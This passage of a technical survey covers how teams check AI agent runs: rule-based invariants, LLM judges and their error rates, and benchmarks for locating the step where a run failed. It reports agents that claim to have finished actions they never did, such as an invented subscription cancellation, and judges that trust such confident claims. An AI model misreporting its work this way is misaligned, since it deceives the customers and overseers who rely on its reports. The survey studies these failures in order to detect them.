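In the refund run, step 6 would pass this test because the agent meant to refund A-1041 and did so. Another invariant requires the agent to ask for clarification before acting on an ambiguous request, and a model might well flag step 3 for breaking it.

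Bi and colleagues compared AgentScope with two simpler methods: one gives a model the whole trace at once, and the other gives it one step at a time. They tested the methods on Who&When and AgentErrata, a new dataset they made by inserting failures into 303 successful runs. The table gives the share of traces in which each method named the exact step at fault without being given the task's solution.

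| Dataset | GPT-4o: AgentScope / better baseline | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentErrata (303 traces) | 30.0% / 8.9% | 31.4% / 3.3% | 35.0% / 17.8% |
| Who&When, automatically generated agents (126) | 28.6% / 16.7% | 25.4% / 25.4% | 36.5% / 34.1% |
| Who&When, hand-built agents (58) | 22.4% / 17.2% | 22.4% / 24.1% | 25.9% / 15.5% |

AgentScope's large gains on AgentErrata are partly due to how the test was built, because the researchers inserted the same ten types of failure that the invariants describe. The results on Who&When are mixed. With GPT-5.1, AgentScope tied with the better baseline on one part and got one fewer trace right on the other. The researchers point out that Who&When usually labels the first mistake, whereas AgentScope looks for the most damaging one.

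AgentScope is also much slower than an ordinary rule. With GPT-4o, it took about 25 seconds on a 4-step trace and about 750 seconds, with 242 model calls, on a 120-step trace. Bi and colleagues argue that predefined invariants make the results more deterministic. The invariants fix the list of questions, but a model still answers them, including whether a tool call fits its schema. An ordinary validator could do much of that schema check faster and with certainty.

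### Guarantees, false alarms and outdated rules

If a deterministic check has no bugs and its input is accurate, a pass proves that the condition held in that run. It proves nothing about conditions that nobody wrote down. How far a rule can prevent a failure depends on where the developer puts it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes three levels of assurance, which the refund limit can illustrate:

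- The prompt tells the model not to refund more than the order's price, and nothing verifies it.
- A program rejects any call with a higher amount.
- The refund tool has no amount field and always pays the order's price, so the agent can't exceed it.

Someone also has to write the rules. Tool developers usually supply the schemas, but only a person who knows the shop's policy can specify that an eligibility check must come before a refund. A language model can draft rules from an agent's prompts, as in *Willful Disobedience* (2026) and AgentRx, but if it misreads the policy, the program will apply the wrong rule every time.

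Answer keys can go wrong in the same way. In the benchmark that Gurram used, the stored list of correct calls contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 verifiable tasks, often because the task-generating software had picked certain values twice. Scoring against those lists would have lowered average accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%.

A rule raises false alarms when it only roughly matches what the developer cares about. One rule in Gurram's monitor stopped a run if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. It stopped 62 GPT-4o mini runs, but only 24% of those tasks had wrong answers when run without the monitor, compared with 56% of all tasks. List numbers and parts of dates had triggered the rule as if they were invented facts. It would also flag the refund agent for writing "within 5 days". Another rule, which stopped a run after its second tool or validation error, was right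 85% of the time. However, these figures rest on the unreliable text-matching score. Under the stricter validator, the monitor as a whole was no better than stopping runs at random.

Rules also go out of date when tools or policies change. If the shop adds "wrong_item" to the permitted refund reasons but not to its separate check, the check will flag valid calls. If it shortens the refund period but keeps the old precondition, the check will approve refunds that the new policy forbids. The second problem is harder to notice because nothing is flagged. Generating the schema check from the tool's definition prevents the first problem, but policy rules need an owner who updates them and reruns them on known good and bad traces after each change.

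## Language models as judges of agent runs

The three rule-based checks passed the wrong refund because none of them could interpret "the second one". A language model can, so many teams also use an LLM judge, a model that reads part or all of a run and assesses it against written criteria. The judge also makes mistakes, and a team has to measure them before interpreting the number of flags.

### How a judge is built

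The designer first decides what the judge sees. The cheapest judges see only the user's request and the agent's final answer. Others assess one step at a time, as AgentScope does when it checks for mismatched actions. Bi and colleagues include three questions in the prompt for that check, one of which is whether the action advances the task. Other judges read the whole trace. The judge in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) receives an entire computer-use run, which can have hundreds of steps, in a single request. For each step, it must state which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether the subgoal was feasible and whether the agent made progress.

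The designer then writes a rubric, which lists the criteria, and chooses an output format that software can read. Many judges return a short JSON object with an explanation followed by a verdict. Because a model writes from left to right, putting the explanation first makes it part of the input for the verdict. Some judges also name the step at fault or choose between repairs. The designer may also give the judge tools, so that it can query a database or open a file instead of relying on the trace.

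Here is a short rubric for the refund example:

```
You will see the customer's message, the full trace with raw tool
results, the refund policy and the final state of both orders.

1. Which order did the customer want refunded? Use only the message
   and the order list, and quote your evidence. If more than one
   order fits, answer UNCLEAR.
2. Does the order_id in the refund_order call match your answer to 1?
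3. Did check_policy return "eligible" for the refunded order before
   the refund?
4. Does a tool result or the final state support every claim in the
   agent's last message?

Return JSON with "evidence", "answers" and "verdict", in that order.
The verdict is PASS, FAIL or CANNOT_TELL.
```

To catch the error, the judge needs the customer's message, the raw order list from step 2 and the order number in step 6. The dates in the list show that the second order was A-1077, but the call used A-1041. The judge should therefore answer "no" to question 2. It should also answer "no" to question 4, because the agent claims to have refunded the second order. If the harness had trimmed the dates from the trace, the right verdict would be CANNOT_TELL. A judge that saw only the request and the final message couldn't distinguish this run from a correct one.

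Question 1 comes first so that the judge identifies the right order before it considers the agent's choice. Even with all the evidence, a judge can miss a wrong value in a tool call. *BabelJudge* (2026) calls this "argument blindness" and tests for it by corrupting a correct run and checking whether the judge prefers the original.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the corrected failure rate

To measure a judge, people label a set of runs as failed or successful and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of failed runs that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of successful runs that it passes. A judge that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. (Papers that treat success as the "positive" result use the two terms the other way round.)

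Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and the agent fails 10% of 1,000 runs.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Successful runs | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| All runs | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 27% of the runs, almost three times the true failure rate, and only 90 of its 270 flags are correct. It is right about most runs, but successful runs so outnumber failures that wrongly flagging 20% of them produces 180 false flags, twice the number of correct ones.

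A team that knows the sensitivity and specificity can work back to the true rate. Let θ be the true failure rate and *p* the share of runs the judge flags. Flags come from failed runs and from successful ones, so

*p* = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

*p* = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

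In the example, θ = (0.27 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.7 = 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and shows that the raw rate can be too high or too low. The judge in the example overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below two thirds and understates it when the true rate is higher.

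The correction fixes only the overall rate, so someone still has to read the flagged runs to find the 180 false flags.

The corrected rate is also uncertain, because the team estimates sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labeled runs. With 100 successful and 100 failed runs labeled, and 1,000 runs to assess, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a range of 0% to about 21% for the failure rate in the example. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so labeling extra successful runs would narrow the range more than labeling extra failed ones. Lee and colleagues recommend labeling a small pilot set first, for example ten runs of each kind, and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labeling between the two.

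The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is close to zero for a poor judge. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the result becomes unstable as this number approaches zero.

### How often judges agree with people

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) used judges during and after a run. Their agents attempted 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and its opening hours. After the agent worked on a subgoal, a judge received the task, the subgoal, the actions so far and a text version of the page, and classified the subgoal as achieved or not. The agent then moved on, tried again or made a new plan. Another judge assessed the whole task at the end. The researchers checked 50 verdicts of each kind by hand and agreed with 41 of the subgoal verdicts (82%) and 43 of the final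 verdicts (86%).

These samples are small, so the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 90% for the step checks and from 74% to 93% for the final evaluations. Agreement also doesn't distinguish missed failures from false alarms. The best model in the study succeeded on only 36.4% of tasks when it followed human-written plans, so a judge that rejected every run could have reached about 64% agreement.

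The best model, gpt-5-nano, was also the judge for all three models in the study. Its lead of 7 percentage points over Claude Haiku 4.5 is hard to interpret because the judge and the researchers disagreed on 14% of the final evaluations they compared.

A high rate of agreement between two evaluators can be misleading. In *AgentLTL*, a judge and a rule-based check each assessed whether tool results supported an agent's answer. They gave the same verdict on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but both rejected most answers, so chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.09.

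*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) separates a judge's wrong approvals from its wrong rejections. It compares 12 LLM judges with labels that six experts gave to 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks, including WebArena. The most precise judge was GPT-4o with a text description of the final page, and 69.8% of the runs it approved had succeeded, according to the experts.

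The benchmarks' own rule-based tests made the opposite error and rejected many successful runs. In one WebArena task, the agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. One agent correctly answered Acadia, but the test rejected the answer because it was a full sentence rather than just the park's name. GPT-4o approved far more of the successful runs than the tests did, though neither ranked the agents reliably. On WebArena, the experts put the GPT-4o agent 9 percentage points ahead of the Qwen2.5-VL agent, while the tests and the GPT-4o judge both put it slightly behind.

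Newer judges are more accurate. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods with five models against human labels for 931 runs by agents that operate phone apps. The judges matched 76% to 91% of the labels, and the most accurate was Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt and 48 screenshots from the run. Pairs of human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before they discussed their differences.

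The following table compares rules and judges on the web tasks and on AndroidWorld, one of the phone benchmarks.

| Tasks | Checker | Successful runs it approved | Approved runs that had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Benchmarks' rules | 55.9% | 83.8% |
| Web | GPT-4o judge | 83.1% | 69.8% |
| AndroidWorld | Benchmark's rules | 87.2% | 98.6% |
| AndroidWorld | GPT-5-mini judge | 93.6% | 86.9% |
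| AndroidWorld | GPT-5.2 judge | 75.6% | 93.7% |

On both sets, the rules rejected more good runs than the best judge in the table did, and the judges approved more bad runs than the rules did. The choice between them therefore depends on which error does more harm. For a refund agent, a missed failure may cost a customer money, whereas a false alarm takes up a few minutes of an employee's time. GPT-5.2 was less accurate overall than the smaller GPT-5-mini, so a team can't assume that a stronger model will be the better judge.

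### Silent failures

These accuracy figures include easy cases, such as an agent that gives up and reports that it failed. Judges have more trouble when the agent's answer looks normal.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulated refund desk much like the invented shop. A scripted agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, pays the refund or escalates the case, and replies. Mohammadi tested judges on 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one inserted fault each, and could compare most of the faulty runs with the correct runs they came from.

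Four of the six fault types, such as a skipped eligibility check, left the agent's reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the type, but it flagged the original, correct runs just as often because the request and reply were the same in both. When Mohammadi showed the same model (Qwen2.5, with 14 billion parameters) every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

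The step-checking judge also did badly on another fault, an invented promise at the end of the reply. One reply ended "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although the agent had not cancelled any subscription. The judge went through the six steps and called the run correct. Mohammadi used four such sentences. The judge flagged one of them all 8 times it appeared, but it flagged the other three only once in 42 runs.

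A smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its sensitivity was 0.99, so it would have looked nearly perfect on a test made up only of failed runs, but its specificity was 0. Sensitivity + specificity − 1 is therefore −0.01, which makes the correction formula useless.

The judge raised no false alarms in 100 runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of its flags would be right. Inserted faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones. When Mohammadi let the Qwen model run the desk itself for 60 episodes, rules identified 13 failures, and the step-checking judge flagged only 6 of them. In the other 7, the agent looked up the order, did nothing further and replied as if it had settled the matter.

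Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined published τ²-bench runs by eight model families and found that in nearly half of the failed airline and retail runs, the agent claimed to have completed an action that it hadn't. Advani then tested whether five judge models, each with five prompts, could distinguish about 95 of these false successes from about 105 real ones. The best of the 25 combinations reached an AUROC of 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. A prompt that included the benchmark's full task specification did no better.

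Mohammadi's step-checking judge may have done so much better because every correct run on the refund desk follows the same short procedure, so a missing step is easy to spot. τ²-bench conversations vary much more, and Advani's comparison left out the failures that agents admitted. Neither study shows how well a judge would catch the lamp refund, since none of Mohammadi's six faults is a valid refund on the wrong order.

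### Known faults and their remedies

Small changes in a judge's instructions can change its verdicts. Mohammadi gave the Qwen judge every step but told it to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to. The judge then caught 69% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, down from 100%.

Even updating the software that runs the model can change a judge's verdicts. After one update, the reply-only judge reversed its verdict on 111 of the 400 runs, while the step-checking judge reversed 8. The reply-only judge lacked the evidence it needed for most of the faults, which may explain why it reversed so many verdicts. A team can keep the model version, prompt and software fixed, and rerun the judge on a labeled set whenever one of them has to change.

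Judges also tend to believe fluent claims. Three of Advani's judges rated failed runs as more complete when the agent ended confidently than when it admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its reasoning and approved the run. However, leniency doesn't always distort comparisons. All three judges in *WorldBench* (2026) were slightly more permissive than human annotators but ranked the agents in the same order.

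Better prompts did little for this problem in Advani's tests. Deleting the agent's last message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC from 0.58 to 0.64 but lowered DeepSeek-R1's, and a checklist of completion criteria barely helped. A simple classifier that Advani trained on word frequencies in labeled runs did far better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. A team that used it to choose 10% of runs for human review would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the runs it flagged were not false successes. Its AUROC also fell to 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, so a team would need labeled runs of its own.

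A judge may make the same mistakes as the agent it assesses, particularly if both run on the same model. For example, a judge that interprets "the second one" as the second order listed would approve the lamp refund. Wang and colleagues tested whether judges favor agents from their own model family and found no sign of it. The Qwen judge's rate of wrongly approving failed runs by agents from its own family was 8.8 percentage points lower than expected, and GPT-5-mini showed no clear difference.

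Different models make different mistakes as judges. Wang and colleagues collected the runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. There were 48 when the methods used GPT-5-mini, mostly good runs that they rejected, and 78 when they used Qwen2.5-VL, nearly all bad runs that they approved. Only 22 runs appeared in both groups, so adding a judge from another model family could expose many of the errors, though someone would still have to settle the disagreements.

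Asking the same judge several times is less useful. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three answers from the step-checking judge, which tripled the time per run and brought no measurable gain. For 32 of the 42 invented promises that the vote missed, the judge had not flagged the run in any of its three answers. Voting across different methods lets a team choose whether to accept more failed runs or reject more successful ones. With GPT-5-mini, Wang and colleagues accepted a run if three of six methods approved it, and 90.0% of the accepted runs had succeeded. Requiring five approvals raised that figure to 95.1% but reduced the share of successful runs accepted from 93.3% to 67.4%.

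A judge that reads only the trace can't see state that the trace doesn't record. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let judges search the web, query databases and files, or operate office software. For the database, file and office tasks, the researchers replayed each run so that the judge could inspect the final state. They scored judges on 516 labeled runs using F1, which combines the share of approvals that are correct with the share of successful runs that the judge approves. Tools raised GPT-5-mini's score from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77. The gains were largest for GPT-5-mini on presentation files, from 45 to 76. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 without tools, so a strong model can make up for some missing evidence.

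In the refund example, a judge with access to `list_orders` could look up the order dates even if the harness had trimmed them from the trace. The shop should give the judge only tools that read data, because a judge with `refund_order` could pay out money by mistake. The shop should also save the state at the end of each run, since the orders may change before the judge checks them.

### Calibration on human labels

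To calibrate a judge, a team measures its sensitivity and specificity on labeled runs, adjusts the rubric if necessary and measures again. The team needs separate runs for adjusting the rubric and for measuring the judge, because a rubric tuned to one set of runs will look better on that set than on new ones.

The human labels are also uncertain. In *AgentRewardBench*, a second annotator agreed with the first on 89.3% of the runs they both labeled. Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as correct once annotators have resolved their disagreements, so their confidence interval doesn't account for mistakes in the labels.

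People also revise their criteria while they grade. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this among nine practitioners grading language model outputs and named it "criteria drift". The graders needed criteria to grade, but they discovered some of them only by looking at outputs. Someone grading refund runs might at first accept any reasonable guess about which order the customer meant, then decide after seeing a few wrong refunds that the agent should have asked. The early and later labels then follow different standards, and the judge will seem to make errors on whichever group its rubric doesn't match. A team can reduce the problem by grading a trial batch, settling the rubric and relabeling that batch before evaluating the judge.

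Calibration can also go out of date when the agent changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing a judge's measured error rates for another model assumes that the judge errs in the same way on both. Suppose a repair makes the refund agent's messages clearer without preventing any failures. The judge from the earlier example now raises fewer false alarms, so its specificity rises from 0.8 to 0.9. It flags 18% of runs instead of 27%, which looks like a large improvement, although the agent still fails 10% of the time. With the old specificity, the correction formula gives a failure rate of −3%. The team would notice that a negative rate is impossible, but a smaller shift in specificity would produce a wrong estimate that looked plausible, so the team also needs labeled runs from after the repair.

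## What a root cause is and how well it can be located

When a check or a judge flags the refund run, an engineer still has to find out where it went wrong and what to change. The critical step is the one the engineer blames for the failure, such as step 3, where the agent mistook the lamp for the second order. The root cause is the condition that led to that step and that someone could change to prevent the failure, such as an order list without dates. Failure attribution is the researchers' term for the search for the responsible step, agent or component. Researchers usually test whether a method finds the critical step, but they disagree about what makes a step critical.

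### Three definitions of the critical step

In Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, the critical step is the earliest one whose correction would turn failure into success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this as a formula. Let *Z* be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and let τᵢ be the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step *i*. Then

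critical step = min { *i* : *Z*(τᵢ) = 0 }

AgentRx defines the root cause as the first error from which the run does not recover. This definition depends only on the run that took place, so an engineer can apply it by listing the errors in the trace and checking which ones the agent later corrected.

In TraceElephant, the benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen and colleagues choose the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. Let *T*ₜ be the first *t* steps of the trace, *C*(*T*ₜ) the set of ways the system could continue from there, and Ω a function that is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. With ⊕ for joining two parts of a run,

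critical step = min { *t* : Ω(*T*ₜ ⊕ *T*′) = 0 for every *T*′ in *C*(*T*ₜ) }

Chen and colleagues also consider what each component is responsible for. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier meant to catch such errors misses it. Chen and colleagues blame the verifier, because the agents could still have recovered until that point. Under the Who&When definition, the agent that invented the fact is to blame, because correcting that earlier step would also have made the run succeed.

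The definitions give different answers even for the refund run. Under the first two, the critical step is step 3. Under TraceElephant's formula it is step 6, because the agent could have reconsidered its choice at any point before the shop paid out. Both answers are useful, because the agent's reasoning needs to improve at step 3 and a last safeguard would have to go at step 6.

### Where the definitions break down

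Suppose the customer also asks for a new delivery address on a third order, and the agent refunds the lamp and then enters the wrong street. Either error is enough to fail the task. Under the Who&When definition, the run has no critical step, because correcting one error leaves the other. Under the other two definitions, only the refund is to blame, and an engineer who fixed only that would see the task fail again. The engineer needs to know about both errors, but each definition identifies at most one step.

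Now suppose the order details at step 4 include the date, and an agent that has misread the list notices its mistake there nine times out of ten. In the tenth run it misses the mistake and refunds the lamp. Who&When and AgentRx put the critical step of that run at step 3, although the agent recovers from the same misreading in the other nine. Step 3 can't be critical under TraceElephant's formula, because most continuations from it succeed.

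A language model picks its words partly at random, so it could nearly always still notice the mistake in some possible continuation. Read literally, the formula's condition that "every feasible continuation fails" is therefore true only after an irreversible action or at the end of a run. Probabilities would describe this case better. If the chance of success is 90% after step 3 and close to zero after step 4, the missed correction at step 4 did more damage than the earlier misreading.

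In the last case, the agent makes no mistake. The description of `list_orders` says the oldest order comes first, but the software returns the newest first, and the list has no dates. The agent correctly concludes from the description that "the second one" is A-1041. Changing its conclusion to A-1077 would still save the run, so the Who&When formula selects step 3. AgentRx's definition requires an error, and the agent made none. TraceElephant's formula again selects the payment. The root cause is the tool description, which isn't a step. To find it, an engineer has to examine what the model received before the critical step.

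### Who&When and its results

Who&When contains 184 failed traces from general assistant tasks, such as questions that require web searches and files. CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a new team of agents for each task, produced 126 of them, and the hand-built team Magentic-One produced the other 58. CaptainAgent's traces have about 9 steps on average, and Magentic-One's have between 5 and 130. Experts labeled the responsible agent, the critical step and the reason for each failure, and settled their differences over several rounds. They judged whether a correction would have made the run succeed without rerunning it.

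The benchmark's creators tested three ways of prompting a model to find the critical step:

- All-at-once: the model receives the whole trace and names the agent and step.
- Step-by-step: the model reads the trace one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers the origin of the failure.
- Binary search: the model says which half of the trace contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

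Binary search needs six answers for a 64-step trace, but one wrong answer leads it to the wrong step. If each answer is right 80% of the time, all six are right only 26% of the time.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the best step accuracies in the original tests were 25.5% on the generated traces and 8.8% on those from the hand-built team. Liao and colleagues later compared ten earlier methods with their own, without showing any method the correct answer to the task. The table gives part of their comparison. The three prompting methods and the new method all used GPT-4o.

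| Method | Generated teams: step | Generated teams: agent | Hand-built team: step | Hand-built team: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 29.1% | 4.2% | 12.0% |
| All-at-once | 15.9% | 59.5% | 5.2% | 48.3% |
| Step-by-step | 17.8% | 28.3% | 6.9% | 34.3% |
| Binary search | 16.6% | 30.1% | 6.9% | 36.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | 50.0% | 66.7% | 32.8% | 74.1% |

On the generated traces, all three prompts found the critical step less often than random choice. The new method works backward from the final failure. It maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, looks separately for loops where the agents make no progress, and collects up to four candidates. It then uses GPT-4o to judge whether correcting each candidate would have prevented the failure. When the model chose the candidates directly, without these maps, step accuracy was only 29.4% on the generated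 traces and 19.0% on the others.

Newer models reach similar scores with an ordinary prompt. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra found the critical step in 52.4% of the generated traces and 35.7% of those from the hand-built team. Claude Opus 5 scored 50.8% and 35.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.0% and 39.3%.

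Small differences between these figures mean little. On the hand-built team's traces, Liao and colleagues' method beat the next-best method by two traces out of 58. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 traces, so one more correct answer on the smaller set would add 3.6 points. In *CatchBench* (2026), a leading model had the top score on 126 Who&When traces, but its score was not clearly distinguishable from those of seven other judges.

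Agent accuracy is higher than step accuracy largely because there are fewer agents to choose from. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), traces involve an average of 3.6 agents in the generated part and 5.7 in the other. Each agent may act many times, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. In that study, all-at-once prompting with GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-built team's traces and the right step in 6.9%. A developer who knows the agent knows whose prompt or tools to examine, but if that agent acted 40 times, the developer still has to find which of those steps was the wrong one.

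### Evidence that the methods are weak

The progress on Who&When is evidence that the first methods were poor. With the same model, a better procedure tripled step accuracy on the generated traces, and newer models did about as well without it. The gains from the procedure and from newer models may not add together. When Liao and colleagues ran their procedure on three newer open models, all three did worse than GPT-4o, with 40% on the generated traces and 25–29% on the others. Liao and colleagues developed their prompts with GPT-4o, which may explain the difference, but this is conjecture.

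Early methods also had too little evidence to work with. Chen and colleagues report that full traces gave a 76% relative improvement in step accuracy, which is the rise from 17% to 30% described earlier. Rerunning parts of a run raised average step accuracy to 33%.

Even with full traces, models had trouble locating errors that took a long time to show. Chen and colleagues divided each Magentic-One trace into thirds. Step accuracy was 52% when the critical step was in the last third, 19% in the middle third and 8% in the first. An early mistake, such as assigning a subtask to the wrong agent, may have no visible effect until a much later step fails.

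Zheng and colleagues tested whether models' internal states contain information about the critical step that is missing from their answers. They ran seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on Who&When traces and recorded the numbers inside each network at the end of every step. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers, to separate critical steps from the rest. On the generated traces, the probes found the critical step in 37–48% of cases, while the best of three prompts for each model found it in 11–24%. On the hand-built team's traces, the probes found it in 18–29% of cases and the best prompts in 4–18%.

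Zheng and colleagues also tried to use this information in the models' answers. Some attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between positions in the text, concentrated on the critical step more often than others. Other heads had the most influence on the step number the model wrote. The researchers took a vote among the first group and added the result to the signal from the second, a technique they call grafting. It beat the best prompt for every model on both sets, scoring 22–38% on the generated traces and 11–29% on the others.

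Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models hold information that their answers leave out. However, the probes were trained on labeled traces, while prompting used none, so a probe may have learned how critical steps in this benchmark tend to look. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this more likely. It ranked steps by their words and letter sequences, using labeled examples but no language model, and found the critical step in 37.5% of 126 Who&When traces. That is close to the weaker probes' scores on the generated traces. The test splits differ, but the comparison shows that word patterns alone can locate many critical steps. Grafting is stronger evidence for Zheng and colleagues' conclusion because it changes the model's own answers, although they needed labels to choose the first group of heads.

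Other trained methods report much higher scores on other benchmarks. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reached 63.3% step accuracy on TracerTraj, where prompted models scored between 18% and 33%. Duan and colleagues' word-based ranker reached 90.9% on Who&When Pro.

TracerTraj and *Who&When Pro* (2026) both contain artificial failures. According to *AgenTracer*, TracerTraj's labels come from rerunning failed traces with changes and from using a program to insert faults. *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark includes only errors that turned success into failure. This fixes a weakness of the original labels, because the injected error is known to have caused the failure. But injected errors may look different from those that agents make on their own.

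*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found large differences of this kind in two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro. A classifier that saw only one step at a time, and so could not compare a claim with earlier evidence, still found the injected error in 100% of the traces from one system and 95% from the other. GPT-4.1 found it in 59% of the traces from the first system.

In the first system's traces, error injection also left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so picking the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, those models lost between 31 and 99 points, while untrained judges lost at most 9.

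High scores on injected errors are therefore weak evidence of accuracy on natural ones. Duan and colleagues' method scored 90.9% on Who&When Pro but 27.1% on TraceElephant, even after they retrained it on TraceElephant's own traces. On a third benchmark, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a classifier that read only the current step's words. The classifier scored higher on injected errors (66% against 48%) but much lower on natural failures (20% against 55%). Nobody has yet shown a trained method that is nearly as accurate on natural failures as the best ones are on injected errors.

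### Evidence that the labels are disputed

People also disagree about where a run went wrong. Three developers labeled TraceElephant's traces, and Chen and colleagues measured their initial agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the responsible step. The developers then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, so the final labels don't show where they first disagreed.

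*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the disagreements between its annotators. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently examined 289 failed traces. They marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, explained each choice and described what the agent should have done. Of the steps that anyone marked, 56.1% were marked by only one expert, 27.8% by two and 16.2% by all three.

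Many of these disagreements arise because analysts have different ideas of how a good run should go. In one of the paper's examples, the agents start by writing code. An analyst who expects them to search the web first marks this as the error, while another accepts the approach and places the failure at a later step. Both can defend their answer, but a benchmark that allows only one label per failure counts one of them as wrong.

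In and colleagues therefore rank steps by how many experts marked them and compare this ranking with a model's. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model ranks the steps with the most marks first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One's traces and 0.79 on traces from generated teams, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for a random ranking. Combining models from different companies helped more than asking one model several times. In and colleagues conclude that models can do this task and that earlier benchmarks made them look incapable.

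That conclusion is too strong, because a ranking score gives partial credit for any marked step and can't be compared directly with the share of exact matches. The experts also never had to choose a single critical step, so two of them could mark different lists of errors and still agree on the most important one. TraceElephant's alpha of 0.64 is better evidence of how far experts agree on the critical step, and it indicates considerable agreement with some disputes.

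Disputed labels probably can't explain the whole gap on Who&When either. By the estimate given earlier, at least 21% of the traces contain too little information. A method that failed on all of these could still score up to 79%, but the best results are about 50% and 39%. Other labels may also be wrong, so the highest achievable score could be lower than 79%. Newer benchmarks can allow for some of this uncertainty. According to *DeFA* (2026), the official scoring for Who&When Pro accepts more than one answer for some traces.

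### Failures without a critical step

Naagarajan and Streif argue that many failures have no critical step to find. They tested this on 596 failed customer-service runs from τ-bench. For each run, they applied the benchmark's correct actions to a fresh database to get the target state. They then looked for the first change the agent made to its own database after which the correct actions could no longer produce that state. This criterion is close to TraceElephant's definition, but a program can check it.

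Only 66 of the 596 failures, or 11.1%, had such a step. The share was about 2% for retail tasks and nearly 40% for airline tasks. In the other runs, the agent stopped too early or handed the customer to a human while the goal was still within reach. Suppose the refund agent looks up both orders, apologizes and ends the conversation. Any step at which it could have continued could be called the root cause, and the database contains no evidence for choosing one over another.

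Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up as the critical step in such runs, but they describe this as a convention. It makes the benchmark easy to beat, because a rule that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. On the failures with a confirmed critical step, the same rule does little better than chance. They recommend reporting how far a method exceeds the best rule that ignores the content of the run. The methods they tested did no better than such a rule on runs where the agent gave up, while several published systems did clearly better on other data.

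The 11% figure may not apply to stronger agents. The agent in these runs was a Llama 3.1 model that succeeded in only about one run in ten, and a weak agent may give up unusually often. In Duan and colleagues' tests, the last-step rule was right on only 2.3% of TraceElephant's traces and 0.8% of the 126 from Who&When, so it can't explain the scores on those two benchmarks. Their labels may still depend on other conventions, such as the rule about verifiers.

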